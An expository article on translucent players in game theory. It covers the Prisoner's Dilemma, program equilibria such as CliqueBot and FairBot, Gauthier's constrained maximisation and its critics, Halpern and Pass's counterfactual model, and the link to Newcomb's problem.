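# Translucent players and partial transparency in game theory

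## The Prisoner's Dilemma between hidden and fully visible players

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which the outcome for each participant, or player, also depends on what the others choose. Its standard models assume that players cannot see one another's plans. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call such players opaque, meaning that if one switches strategy, the others carry on exactly as before. At the opposite extreme, theorists also study transparent players, who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. Most real dealings lie somewhere between. For example, news of a planned lawsuit may leak out of a boardroom, or a guilty face may reveal that someone means to break a promise. A player is translucent when others might notice a change of plan, but might not. More generally, partial transparency means that players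 learn something, but not everything, about each other's strategies before they act.

Transparency matters most in games where each player could gain by secretly abandoning an arrangement that benefits both. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest such game.

### The game and its numbers

Two players each choose, once, to cooperate or to defect. In *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014), a player who cooperates lowers their own payoff by c and gives the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A player who defects does neither. This section uses b = 3 and c = 1. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both are better off if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by using the other's space while keeping their own closed.

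The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the argument for defecting case by case. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating for both players. Two players who reason this way get 0 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

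A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, because a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whichever the other player chooses.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In this game, the minimax payoff is 0, because the harshest thing the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too.

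Trust does not change the result when players are opaque. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. Cooperating then yields 3β − 1 on average and defecting yields 3β. Defecting is better by 1, the amount a player gives up by cooperating, for every value of β, so a player who is sure the other will cooperate has just as much reason to defect as one who expects defection. The calculation uses the same β for both choices because opacity means that a player's choice does not affect the chance that the other cooperates.

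Some writers have tried to reach cooperation while keeping the players opaque to each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, trace one attempt to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. On this argument, two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike, so each can treat the choice as one between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. But similarity alone doesn't let either player check the other's conclusion, and a player who expects the other to cooperate still earns 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues say it is controversial whether similarity is enough, and they make the stronger assumption that each player can predict the other by reading its code.

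### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the text of the other and then chooses to cooperate or defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe this in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* as a higher-level game between the programs' designers. A Nash equilibrium of that game is called a program equilibrium.

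Tennenholtz takes from John von Neumann the idea that a program is both a set of instructions to carry out and a file to read and compare. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares its own text with the other player's, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. LaVictoire and colleagues nickname it CliqueBot.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both copies cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the remaining copy defects. The player who deviated then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. An opaque player might earn 3 by defecting while the other cooperates, but that payoff is unavailable here because the program never cooperates with a defector.

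Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), had earlier arrived at the same program independently. Ariel Rubinstein wrote about such games in 1998, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) cites both him and Tennenholtz for the general theorem described below. Ken Binmore had also considered players who exchange their code before a game, but he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

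The program's weakness is that it cooperates only with its own exact text. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that the two early versions would therefore defect against each other, since Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula in recursion theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, and so treat two opponents the same if they act alike.

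LaVictoire and colleagues use proof instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No defector can exploit it, provided the proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. The result follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and a proof of it would make it true because FairBot cooperates when it finds such a proof. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate, even if they are written in different languages. Critch and colleagues work with versions that search only for proofs up to a fixed length,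 which a real machine could in principle run.

Tennenholtz's main result applies well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is a folk theorem, a type of result best known from repeated games. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies, including random mixtures of actions, produces it. It is individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax payoff. Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational.

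For the Prisoner's Dilemma, one half of this result is easy to prove. A program that always defects guarantees its player at least 0 against any opponent, so no equilibrium can give a player less. The other half needs a more elaborate variant of CliqueBot. Its text lists the action each player should take and, for each player, the punishment that holds that player to the minimax payoff. If all the submitted texts match, every program plays its listed action. If one player's text differs, the others carry out the punishment listed for that player. A player who would have received at least the minimax payoff therefore gains nothing by submitting a different program.

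The theorem allows many outcomes. Let the first player cooperate with probability x and the second with probability y. Their average payoffs are 3y − x and 3x − y, and both are at least 0 as long as neither probability is less than a third of the other. If the first player always cooperates and the second does so half the time, their average payoffs are 0.5 and 2.5, and this agreement is a program equilibrium, as is the even split. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium if both submit programs that always defect. Full transparency therefore makes cooperation possible but does not determine whether the players will cooperate or on what terms. Oesterheld and colleagues list this abundance of equilibria as a drawback of full transparency.

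Tennenholtz's proof also has technical limits. His programs contain no loops, which guarantees that they halt, and they randomise independently of one another. The second restriction makes no difference in the game used here, because the payoffs are additive and independent randomisation can already produce every average of the four outcomes' payoffs. It matters in games where players want to toss one shared coin. Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to such correlated play in 2010. Fortnow (2009), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allowed general programs by making payoffs shrink the longer a program computes.

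### The ground between

Language-model agents now play program games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they submit Python programs that read each other before playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Still, LaVictoire and colleagues regard the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of their own set-up, and they think people's ability to read one another resembles it only very slightly. Weaker kinds of visibility differ in what a player sees, how accurately, which players can see, and what they give up to do so.

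One player may see another's act, intention, disposition or program. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern already imagined a player who somehow "finds out" the adversary's strategy, and the simplest way to do that is to move second, after the adversary has acted. An intention can still be revised by its owner. A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, which others can come to recognise long before any particular choice arises. Seeing the program reveals the most, because it fixes what its owner would do against every possible opponent, whereas seeing that someone is about to defect doesn't show how they would have treated a different partner.

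An observer can miss a defection or see one where there is none. The observer's view can also be correct but coarse. Oesterheld and colleagues let programs see a single number for how much they differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses "transparency maps" that range from seeing nothing to seeing the exact program.

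Games with visible players can also differ in who sees whom. In Tennenholtz's game every player reads every other, but in other cases one player may be visible to another who stays hidden, or the observer may not be a player. Capraro and Halpern mention two reasons why a person might worry about being visible: the opponent may find out about a defection and defect in return, or other people in the same social group may find out and think worse of the defector. Their calculations model the opponent's response.

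In most of these models, a player can observe another without spending money or time. In practice, spying takes money and reading a long program takes time, so a player will want to know beforehand whether the information is worth getting.

### How likely must detection be?

Halpern and Pass begin with two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a larger penalty p. Each firm has to discuss the decision with its board, and each believes that the decision will leak with probability ε and that the other firm will sue as well if it hears of a lawsuit. If pε is greater than r, neither firm sues. With r = 1 and p = 3, every payoff is 2 less than in the table, which doesn't change what a player should do.

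The same reasoning works directly on b and c. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate, and believes that the other would notice a defection with probability α and answer it by defecting. The letter α stands for this detection belief from here on. Cooperating brings b − c. Defecting saves the cost, but the benefit arrives only if the other fails to notice, so it brings (1 − α)b on average. Cooperating is at least as good when

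b − c ≥ (1 − α)b, which simplifies to α ≥ c/b.

In the running game, the threshold for cooperating is a detection probability α of 1/3. A player who believes α is 1/5 expects 2.4 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so defects. If α is 1/2, defecting yields only 1.5, so the player cooperates. A defector saves c for certain and loses b with probability α, so the smaller c is relative to b, the less visible the players need to be. With b = 10 and c = 1, an α of 1/10 is enough. An opaque player has α = 0 and never reaches the threshold, while facing CliqueBot is equivalent to α = 1.

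This condition assumes that the other player would otherwise cooperate. Capraro and Halpern instead let the player expect cooperation only with probability β. Cooperating then brings βb − c and defecting brings (1 − α)βb, so the condition becomes αβb ≥ c. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the threshold for α in the running game rises from 1/3 to 2/3. If β is below 1/3, even certain detection does not make cooperation the better choice, because a partner who was probably going to defect anyway has little cooperation to withdraw. Mutual cooperation therefore requires both players to feel visible enough and to expect cooperation. When neither expects it, visibility does not help, and in the model of Duclaux and colleagues mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

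The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which would deprive an honest cooperator of the benefit and make cooperating less attractive. And it assumes that the other player notices a defection in time to respond. If the other player notices half of all defections, but half of those only after making an irrevocable choice, the probability of a timely response is 1/4, and defecting has the higher payoff.

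Timing is also awkward to model. Halpern and Pass modeled what each player believes would happen after switching strategy. They had considered adding the leaks to the game as extra moves, but a response to a leak may itself leak and provoke a further response, with no natural end. It also becomes unclear what it means to intend an action that one may still revise. The α in the threshold is likewise a belief, and Capraro and Halpern stress that their results do not depend on what the other player actually does.

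## Gauthier's translucent agents and when a cooperative disposition pays

The threshold α ≥ c/b applies to a single choice by a player who fears that the other player will notice a planned defection. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked more broadly what sort of person it is advantageous to be if others can partly tell what sort of person one is. He wanted to show that people who care only about their own goals still have reason to keep agreements that benefit everyone, even when nobody enforces them.

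### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

Gauthier starts from the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who keeps agreements only when doing so benefits him. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) reconstructs the argument from there. The Foole is a straightforward maximiser, who always chooses the act that benefits him most given what the others will do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan if she expects the others to do theirs, and otherwise behaves like the Foole. Darwall (2022) explains why Gauthier thinks the Foole's theory of rationality defeats itself. People who live by it will often do worse, by its own measure, than people who keep their agreements, because others will not make agreements with them.

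For the Prisoner's Dilemma, *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) reduces Gauthier's definition to the rule that a constrained maximiser cooperates if and only if she expects more from cooperating than from mutual defection. In the running game, if she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability β, her expected payoff from cooperating is 3β − 1, so she cooperates whenever β is above 1/3. A straightforward maximiser never cooperates.

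Straightforward and constrained maximisers can behave alike for most of a series of games. Both might trade favours, since defecting now could lose them cooperation later. But McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that they behave differently in the last round of a series with a known end, where only a constrained maximiser still cooperates with someone she takes to be another constrained maximiser.

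Gauthier's constrained maximiser also holds out for nearly fair terms, close to an even split, because someone known to accept any deal better than mutual defection would attract lopsided offers, such as 0.5 for her and 2.5 for the other player.

### Gauthier's inequality

Gauthier first considers an argument against constraint. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximisers, and that they would cooperate with a newcomer whatever the newcomer's disposition. A straightforward maximiser then averages 3r, and a constrained maximiser, who defects against defectors, averages 2r. Gauthier rejects this because constrained maximisers would not cooperate with someone they knew to be a straightforward maximiser. If everyone's disposition is fully visible, the straightforward maximiser gets 0 from everybody, while the constrained maximiser still averages 2r. McClennen attributes the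 constrained maximiser's advantage to the opportunities that other people offer her. Once she has such an opportunity, she chooses the act with the lower payoff.

Gauthier concedes that real people are neither transparent nor opaque. He calls them translucent, meaning that others can tell whether they are disposed to cooperate "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork".

To work out when constraint is advantageous among such people, Gauthier scales the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u″ and mutual defection is worth less, u′. Adding 1 to every payoff in the running game and dividing by 4 gives u″ = 0.75 and u′ = 0.25. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained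 one exploits her, because she fails to recognise him while he recognises her. As before, r is the share of constrained maximisers, and so the chance that a random partner is one of them.

A constrained maximiser gets u′ unless one of two things happens. With probability rp she meets another constrained maximiser and they recognise each other, which adds u″ − u′. With probability (1 − r)q she meets a straightforward maximiser who exploits her, which costs her u′. Her expected payoff is

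u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser also gets u′ unless he exploits someone, which happens with probability rq and adds 1 − u′. His expected payoff is

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Her payoff is the higher one when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

Esmaeili quotes this inequality from Gauthier. The fraction (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) compares a player's gain from exploiting with the gain from cooperating. The rest of the right-hand side accounts for the losses to constrained maximisers when others exploit them, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

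In the running game, the right-hand side is 1.5 + 0.5(1 − r)/r. When nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, mutual recognition has to be about 1.5 times as likely as exploitation. This ratio rises to 2 when half the population are constrained maximisers, 6 when a tenth are, and 51 when one in a hundred is.

Gauthier's inequality reduces to the earlier condition α > c/b when almost everyone is a constrained maximiser and they always recognise each other, so that p is 1. Constraint then pays if q is below 2/3, meaning that a straightforward maximiser fails more than a third of the time to exploit his partner. The full inequality also accounts for the losses from failing to recognise another constrained maximiser and from living among people who were never going to cooperate.

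### What a small group of cooperators needs

Take p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, a ratio of about 2.7. In the original payoffs, where mutual defection is worth 0, constrained maximisers who make up half the population average 0.65 and straightforward maximisers average 0.45. If constrained maximisers are only a tenth of the population, they average −0.11, which is worse than the 0 they would get by never cooperating. They recognise each other just as well, but meet too seldom for the gains to offset their losses to straightforward maximisers. The two dispositions break even when constrained maximisers are 30 per cent of the population.

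So a few cooperators scattered through a large population of defectors need to be extremely good judges of character. A small group can ease this requirement by dealing mostly with its own members, because the formula depends on the chance that the next partner is a constrained maximiser. If four in five of the members' dealings are with each other, the required ratio falls to about 1.6, however small the group is. This assumes that a member who secretly became a straightforward maximiser would keep meeting the same mix of people.

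For two constrained maximisers to cooperate, each must recognise the other. If each does so 90 per cent of the time, independently, p is only 0.81. In most of the remaining cases one cooperates and the other mistakenly defects, and Gauthier leaves these accidents out of his calculation. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to the model and examines what limits apply to the probabilities. In the running game, omitting these accidents makes constraint look slightly worse than it is. The player who mistakenly defects gets 3 and the other loses 1, so a constrained maximiser equally likely to be either player averages 1 from such a meeting, where Gauthier's formula counts 0.

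### Visibility and deception

Gauthier's whole argument depends on the probabilities p and q, and critics have asked why he can assume favourable values. Ken Binmore, who also rejected the case for cooperation between players who exchange their code, calls this kind of reasoning the transparent disposition fallacy. He doubts that rational people can commit themselves in advance to a way of playing, or that others could detect such a commitment. If he is right, each player is choosing only between two acts, and defection dominates.

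McClennen describes a game in which even straightforward maximisers cooperate. Two players announce their choices, and each may revise after seeing the other's announcement. When both stand by their last announcement, a referee carries out the choices. Neither player can defect unilaterally, because the other would see it and revise. A constrained maximiser therefore acts no differently from a straightforward maximiser who plays well. Gauthier needs players to be visible enough to each other that a cooperative disposition pays, but they must still be able to profit by defecting at the end, because otherwise the constraint makes no difference to what they do.

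Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral* (1989), pressed the problem of people who are good at seeming trustworthy. In Gauthier's formula, q is both how often a constrained maximiser gets fooled and how often a straightforward maximiser fools someone. For a particular person, these rates can differ a good deal. Suppose 90 per cent of the population are constrained maximisers and p is 0.8. Someone whom others fool 30 per cent of the time averages 1.41 as a constrained maximiser. If he could fool others only 30 per cent of the time, he would average 0.81 as a straightforward maximiser and should choose constraint. If he could fool them 70 per cent of the time, he would average 1.89 and have no reason to choose constraint, even though the inequality holds comfortably for the population.

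According to Esmaeili, Gauthier answers that people who want the benefits of cooperation must train themselves to tell sincerity from insincerity. When constraint looks irrational, Gauthier says, the real failure is that people have neglected this ability. The advice makes sense for everyone who deals with deceivers, since it lowers q. But it doesn't affect a deceiver who stays ahead of his neighbours' training, and the argument can't establish how well people can read one another, which is an empirical question.

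### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Suppose the inequality holds and a person has become a constrained maximiser. She faces someone who is certain to cooperate, so she can get 3 by defecting or 2 by cooperating. As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that cooperating is rational in two steps. It is rational to acquire the disposition because having it gives her the best payoff, and once she has acquired it, it is rational to act on it. Many critics accept that the disposition can be beneficial but deny that this makes acting on it rational.

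Parfit (2001) tests the inference with threats. He grants Gauthier that people are too translucent to seem trustworthy while remaining free to cheat, though that would be best for them. In that case, people could also benefit from being disposed always to carry out threats, or always to ignore them. In his example, a person with the first disposition demands food from a person with the second, and threatens to set off a bomb that will kill them both if refused. The threat fails and the bomb goes off. Each acted on a disposition that they had good reason to acquire. If Gauthier's principle is right, neither acted irrationally, even though either could have prevented both deaths at the last moment.

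In the 1980s Gauthier was willing to accept something close to this, when he defended carrying out a failed nuclear threat if it had been rational to make it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he narrowed the principle so that acting on a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted the plan. This separates agreements from threats. A constrained maximiser who keeps her side of an agreement gets 2, where without her disposition she would have got 0. A person who carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if they had never made it. Still, the narrower principle does not really explain why someone who could take 3 should compare 2 with what she would have got if she had been a different kind of person.

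McClennen tries to remove the conflict. His resolute chooser adopts a plan and then prefers to carry it out, because her preferences among acts depend on the plan she is following. She never acts against her current preferences, so McClennen admits that "constrained" may be the wrong word for her. Most theorists treat preferences that shift with context in this way as a mistake, but he suggests that they are rational where they are useful.

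MacIntosh argues that a disposition could be either of two things, neither of which gives Gauthier what he wants. It might be a psychological mechanism that its owner cannot undo, which would cause her to cooperate without making it rational. Or it might be a new set of preferences, in which case cooperating maximises her satisfaction and nothing constrains her. This objection to deriving morality from self-interest is hard to answer. It matters less for whether translucent players will cooperate, because either kind of disposition would be enough, as long as others can recognise it and it lasts until the moment of choice.

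### More dispositions than two

Gauthier compares only two dispositions. Mintoff notes that Gauthier can therefore show at most that constrained maximisation is better than straightforward maximisation, and Holly Smith and several others objected that people might choose a different disposition.

Smith was also among those who noticed that two constrained maximisers might fail to cooperate even if each could see the other's disposition perfectly. Each cooperates if she expects the other to, but knowing this about each other gives neither a reason to expect cooperation. FairBot escapes a similar circle through Löb's theorem, but people do not search for proofs about each other. One repair is to define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers, which Mintoff rejects as circular. CliqueBot avoids that problem because it compares two texts without having to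 interpret them. Richmond Campbell suggested that people instead look for whether the other would cooperate when moving second, after a partner who cooperated. A straightforward maximiser would defect and take the 3, so this trait distinguishes the two types and can be defined without reference to constrained maximisation.

Another objection is that Gauthier treats the others' dispositions, and therefore r, as fixed while one person chooses hers. But he had insisted that people choosing acts should treat others' choices as responsive to their own, and Mintoff finds it inconsistent to drop this when they choose dispositions. Franssen similarly concludes that the argument works for a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, but not for rational actors who are all choosing at once. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, someone should choose constraint if she expects more than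 30 per cent of the others to choose it, but not if she expects fewer, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

Peter Danielson studied other dispositions by building them. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), his players are computer programs that can let other programs read and run them. This also avoids the dispute over acts, because a program never reconsiders its disposition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some pairs of programs loop endlessly, for example when one tries to copy the other's move and the other tries to do the opposite. Danielson managed to write an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperates with its own copies. He also wrote a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only if the other program would respond to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection.

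The table gives the row program's payoff in the running game.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Constrained maximiser** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximiser, and it does better by exploiting any program that always cooperates. This is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted self-interest to lead to something recognisable as morality, because self-interest among these programs favours one that cooperates only with those that could retaliate.

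The reciprocal cooperator's advantage depends on knowing how the other player would respond to a defection, not just that the other player is about to cooperate. A translucent player who tries to exploit unconditional cooperators might mistake a constrained maximiser for one. If the constrained maximiser notices the planned defection and also defects, the translucent player gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by cooperating. Trying to exploit a cooperative partner is therefore worthwhile only for a player who is more than two-thirds sure that the partner would cooperate regardless.

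## Counterfactual beliefs in the Halpern and Pass model

In Halpern and Pass's lawsuit example, neither firm sues if the expected penalty from a leak, pε, is greater than the reward r. They suggest that, by the same reasoning, two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

Each firm's belief about what its rival will do depends on what the firm itself does. Standard game theory treats players as opaque, so it cannot represent such beliefs. Halpern and Pass wanted to represent them in any game and to work out which strategies rational players could then follow.

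Halpern and Pass leave the original game unchanged and describe only what each player believes would happen if she changed her strategy. A belief such as "if we sued, they would sue" is a counterfactual, a conditional about something the believer does not do. If Halpern and Pass had instead added the leaks to the game as extra moves, they would have had to specify how likely each leak is and to cover a player who has heard nothing but suspects a change of plan. The responses would also have had no natural end. In the 1960s, Nigel Howard had players choose rules for reacting to each other's strategies, then rules for reacting to those rules, and so on without end.

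### States, beliefs and closest states

The model has a set of states. Each state specifies every player's strategy and beliefs, where a player's beliefs are the probabilities she assigns to states. Every player is certain of her own strategy and beliefs but may be unsure or wrong about everyone else's.

Halpern and Pass then add a closest-state function. Given a state, a player and an alternative strategy, it returns the state that would result if the player switched to that strategy. The player must follow the new strategy in the returned state, and "switching" to the strategy she already follows must change nothing. Apart from these two requirements, the new state can differ from the old one in any way, including in what the other players do. If a switch would set off a chain of reactions, the function returns the state reached after the reactions settle. The idea comes from the philosophers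 Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who held that "if A were true, B would be true" is correct when, among the situations where A is true, B holds in those most similar to the actual one.

Suppose that in the running game the row player considers two states equally likely, and both players cooperate in each. In the sealed state, the column player would still cooperate if she switched to defecting. In the leaky state, he would find out and defect too. Cooperating gives her 2 in either state. To evaluate defecting, she replaces each state with the closest one in which she defects and keeps the probabilities the same. She then gets 3 if the state was sealed and 0 if it was leaky, an average of 1.5, so she cooperates. The function returns a single state each time, even though the leak is a matter of chance, because her uncertainty is about which state she starts in.

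A player is rational at a state if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff, given her current beliefs about what would happen if she switched. Halpern and Pass give the example of a cautious person considering a reckless strategy. He may expect a different outcome than he would in a reckless frame of mind, and the model uses his cautious expectation.

### Minimax dominance

Rationality in this sense excludes very little unless players also believe that the others are rational. Halpern and Pass therefore study common counterfactual belief of rationality. Under this condition, every player is rational, and each believes that the others are rational and would still be rational if she switched strategy. Each also believes that the others share this belief and would still hold it if she switched, and so on. The condition covers what would happen after a switch because a player might otherwise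 refuse to switch for fear of a reaction that no rational opponent would carry out. She need not believe that she herself would be rational after the switch, since she has no reason to think that a strategy she rejects would be rational for her.

The main theorem identifies the strategies that are compatible with this condition. One strategy minimax dominates another if its worst possible payoff is higher than the other's best possible payoff. In symbols, σ′ minimax dominates σ when

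min u(σ′, τ) > max u(σ, τ),

where u is the player's payoff and the minimum and maximum each run over everything the others might do, τ. Remove every strategy that another one minimax dominates. This leaves a smaller game, in which further strategies may now be minimax dominated, so remove those, and continue until nothing more goes. Halpern and Pass prove that players can follow a strategy under common counterfactual belief of rationality if and only if it survives this process. Salcedo (2013), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, independently arrived at the same test, which he calls absolute dominance.

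The main step of the proof shows that a player can justify a strategy if no alternative minimax dominates it. She can believe that the others are doing whatever suits her best, and that if she switched they would do whatever suits her least. If some alternative does minimax dominate the strategy, even these beliefs cannot justify it. Minimax dominated strategies have to be removed repeatedly because a rational opponent will not use a removed strategy, either as a plan or in response to a switch.

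In the running game, cooperation's best payoff is 2 and defection's worst is 0, so cooperation survives. It survives in every Prisoner's Dilemma of this kind, since b − c is always above 0. The usual argument for defecting holds the other player's choice fixed, so it doesn't apply to a player who believes that the other's choice would change with hers.

Defection also survives, because its best payoff, 3, exceeds cooperation's worst, −1, so all four outcomes survive. For example, the row player may cooperate because she believes that the column player is cooperating and would retaliate if she defected, when he is actually defecting. The theorem requires players to have beliefs that make their choices rational, but those beliefs can be false.

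Halpern and Pass give a game in which the process does remove strategies. Two players each announce a whole number from 1 to some limit. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever announced the larger gets an extra 0.5. With a limit of 3, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other announces 1 | Other announces 2 | Other announces 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announce 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Announce 2** | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
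| **Announce 3** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Announcing 1 yields at most 1, while announcing a higher number yields at least 1.5, even if the other player reacts in the most hostile way. No belief about reactions could therefore make a player announce 1, so 1 is eliminated. Once neither player will announce 1, announcing 2 yields exactly 2 and announcing 3 yields at least 2.5, so 2 is eliminated too and both players announce 3.

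The ordinary theory is a special case of the model. If the closest-state function always leaves the other players' strategies and beliefs unchanged, so that every deviation is unilateral, then common counterfactual belief of rationality allows exactly the rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other players will do, where that belief allows them only rationalizable strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection is rationalizable.

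Halpern and Pass also sketch an intermediate case, in which the probability a player assigns to any event concerning the others changes by at most ε when she considers a switch. The ordinary theory corresponds to ε = 0 and the unrestricted model to ε = 1. They leave this case for future work, but the running game shows how it limits cooperation. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability β if she cooperates and β′ if she defects. Her expected payoffs are 3β − 1 and 3β′, so cooperating is rational only if β exceeds β′ by at least 1/3. If ε is below 1/3, she has to defect.

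### Players who know each other's strategies

Players in a Nash equilibrium are usually assumed to know what the others are doing. Halpern and Pass add this assumption to their model, which rules out mistaken beliefs such as those of the row player who cooperates with a defector. The remaining strategies are those that survive the removal process and give each player at least what she could guarantee herself in the reduced game. The result is the same whether the players know only each other's strategies or the entire state.

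In the running game, a player can guarantee herself 0 by defecting. Cooperating with a known defector gives her −1, which rules out the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain.

For this game, the result agrees with Tennenholtz's theorem on program equilibria if the players do not randomise. The two results can differ in other games, because a program can carry out a punishment that hurts the player who submitted it. In the number game, suppose both players submit a program that announces 2 if the two programs have the same text and 1 otherwise. Each gets 2, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1.5, so this is a program equilibrium. Translucent players cannot sustain this outcome, because a player who considers announcing 3 instead knows that a rational opponent would never respond with 1, and so expects at least 2.5.

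The difference comes entirely from requiring that players would remain rational after a switch. If players only have to believe that the others are rational as things stand, Halpern and Pass show that every outcome giving each player at least her guaranteed payoff becomes possible again, including the one in which both announce 2. This is close to the result for programs, but it doesn't require players to read each other's code.

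### A leak or a piece of evidence

In Halpern and Pass's example, one firm's decision leaks and its rival acts on the leak. A player who believes "if I defect, he will defect" for this kind of reason is reading the conditional causally, since she thinks her defection would bring about his. But she might also believe it without thinking that anything passes between them, because she thinks the two of them are so alike that her own choice is a good sign of his. This is the evidential reading.

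The evidential calculation uses probabilities that are conditional on each choice. Let p now stand for the probability that the other player's choice matches hers, whichever she makes. If she cooperates, he cooperates with probability p and she expects pb − c. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1 − p and she expects (1 − p)b. Cooperating is better when

(2p − 1)b > c.

In the running game this requires the accuracy p to be above 2/3. This threshold is higher than the detection probability of 1/3 because even a useless indicator, such as a coin toss, matches her choice half the time. At an accuracy of 2/3, his probability of cooperating falls from 2/3 to 1/3 if she defects, which is again a drop of 1/3.

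Decision theorists know this calculation from Newcomb's problem. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) describes a version in which a person may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor with a perfect record has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory, which considers only an act's effects, recommends taking both boxes because the choice cannot change their contents. Evidential decision theory, which uses conditional probabilities, recommends taking only the opaque box.

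Lewis (1979) argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner". The match is exact if 1 is added to every payoff in the running game. The transparent box then holds 1, the cost that a defector saves, and the opaque box holds 3 if the other player cooperates. Cooperating means taking only the opaque box. According to Lewis, nobody has to predict the choice beforehand. There only has to be a process that could have supported a prediction, and it may run before, during or after the choice. His best example is a replica of the chooser who faces a replica of the choice, and a sufficiently similar fellow prisoner serves as one.

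Brams (1975) had already made a similar structural comparison in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, describing the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects the identification. The two problems have matching payoffs but may differ in the evidence available. In Newcomb's problem the predictor's record is given, whereas a prisoner has to find her own reasons for thinking that the other prisoner is a good replica of her. She also needs stronger reasons, because with Newcomb's sums of money, evidential reasoning favours taking one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

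The two readings lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If the firms could prevent leaks from their boardrooms, the causal reason for not suing would disappear, but a firm that regarded its rival as a near copy of itself would have as much reason to hold back as before. The same is true if the rival has already acted irrevocably but the firm doesn't yet know how. Once the firm knows, neither reading gives it a reason to hold back, because its choice can no longer change what the rival does or reveal anything about it.

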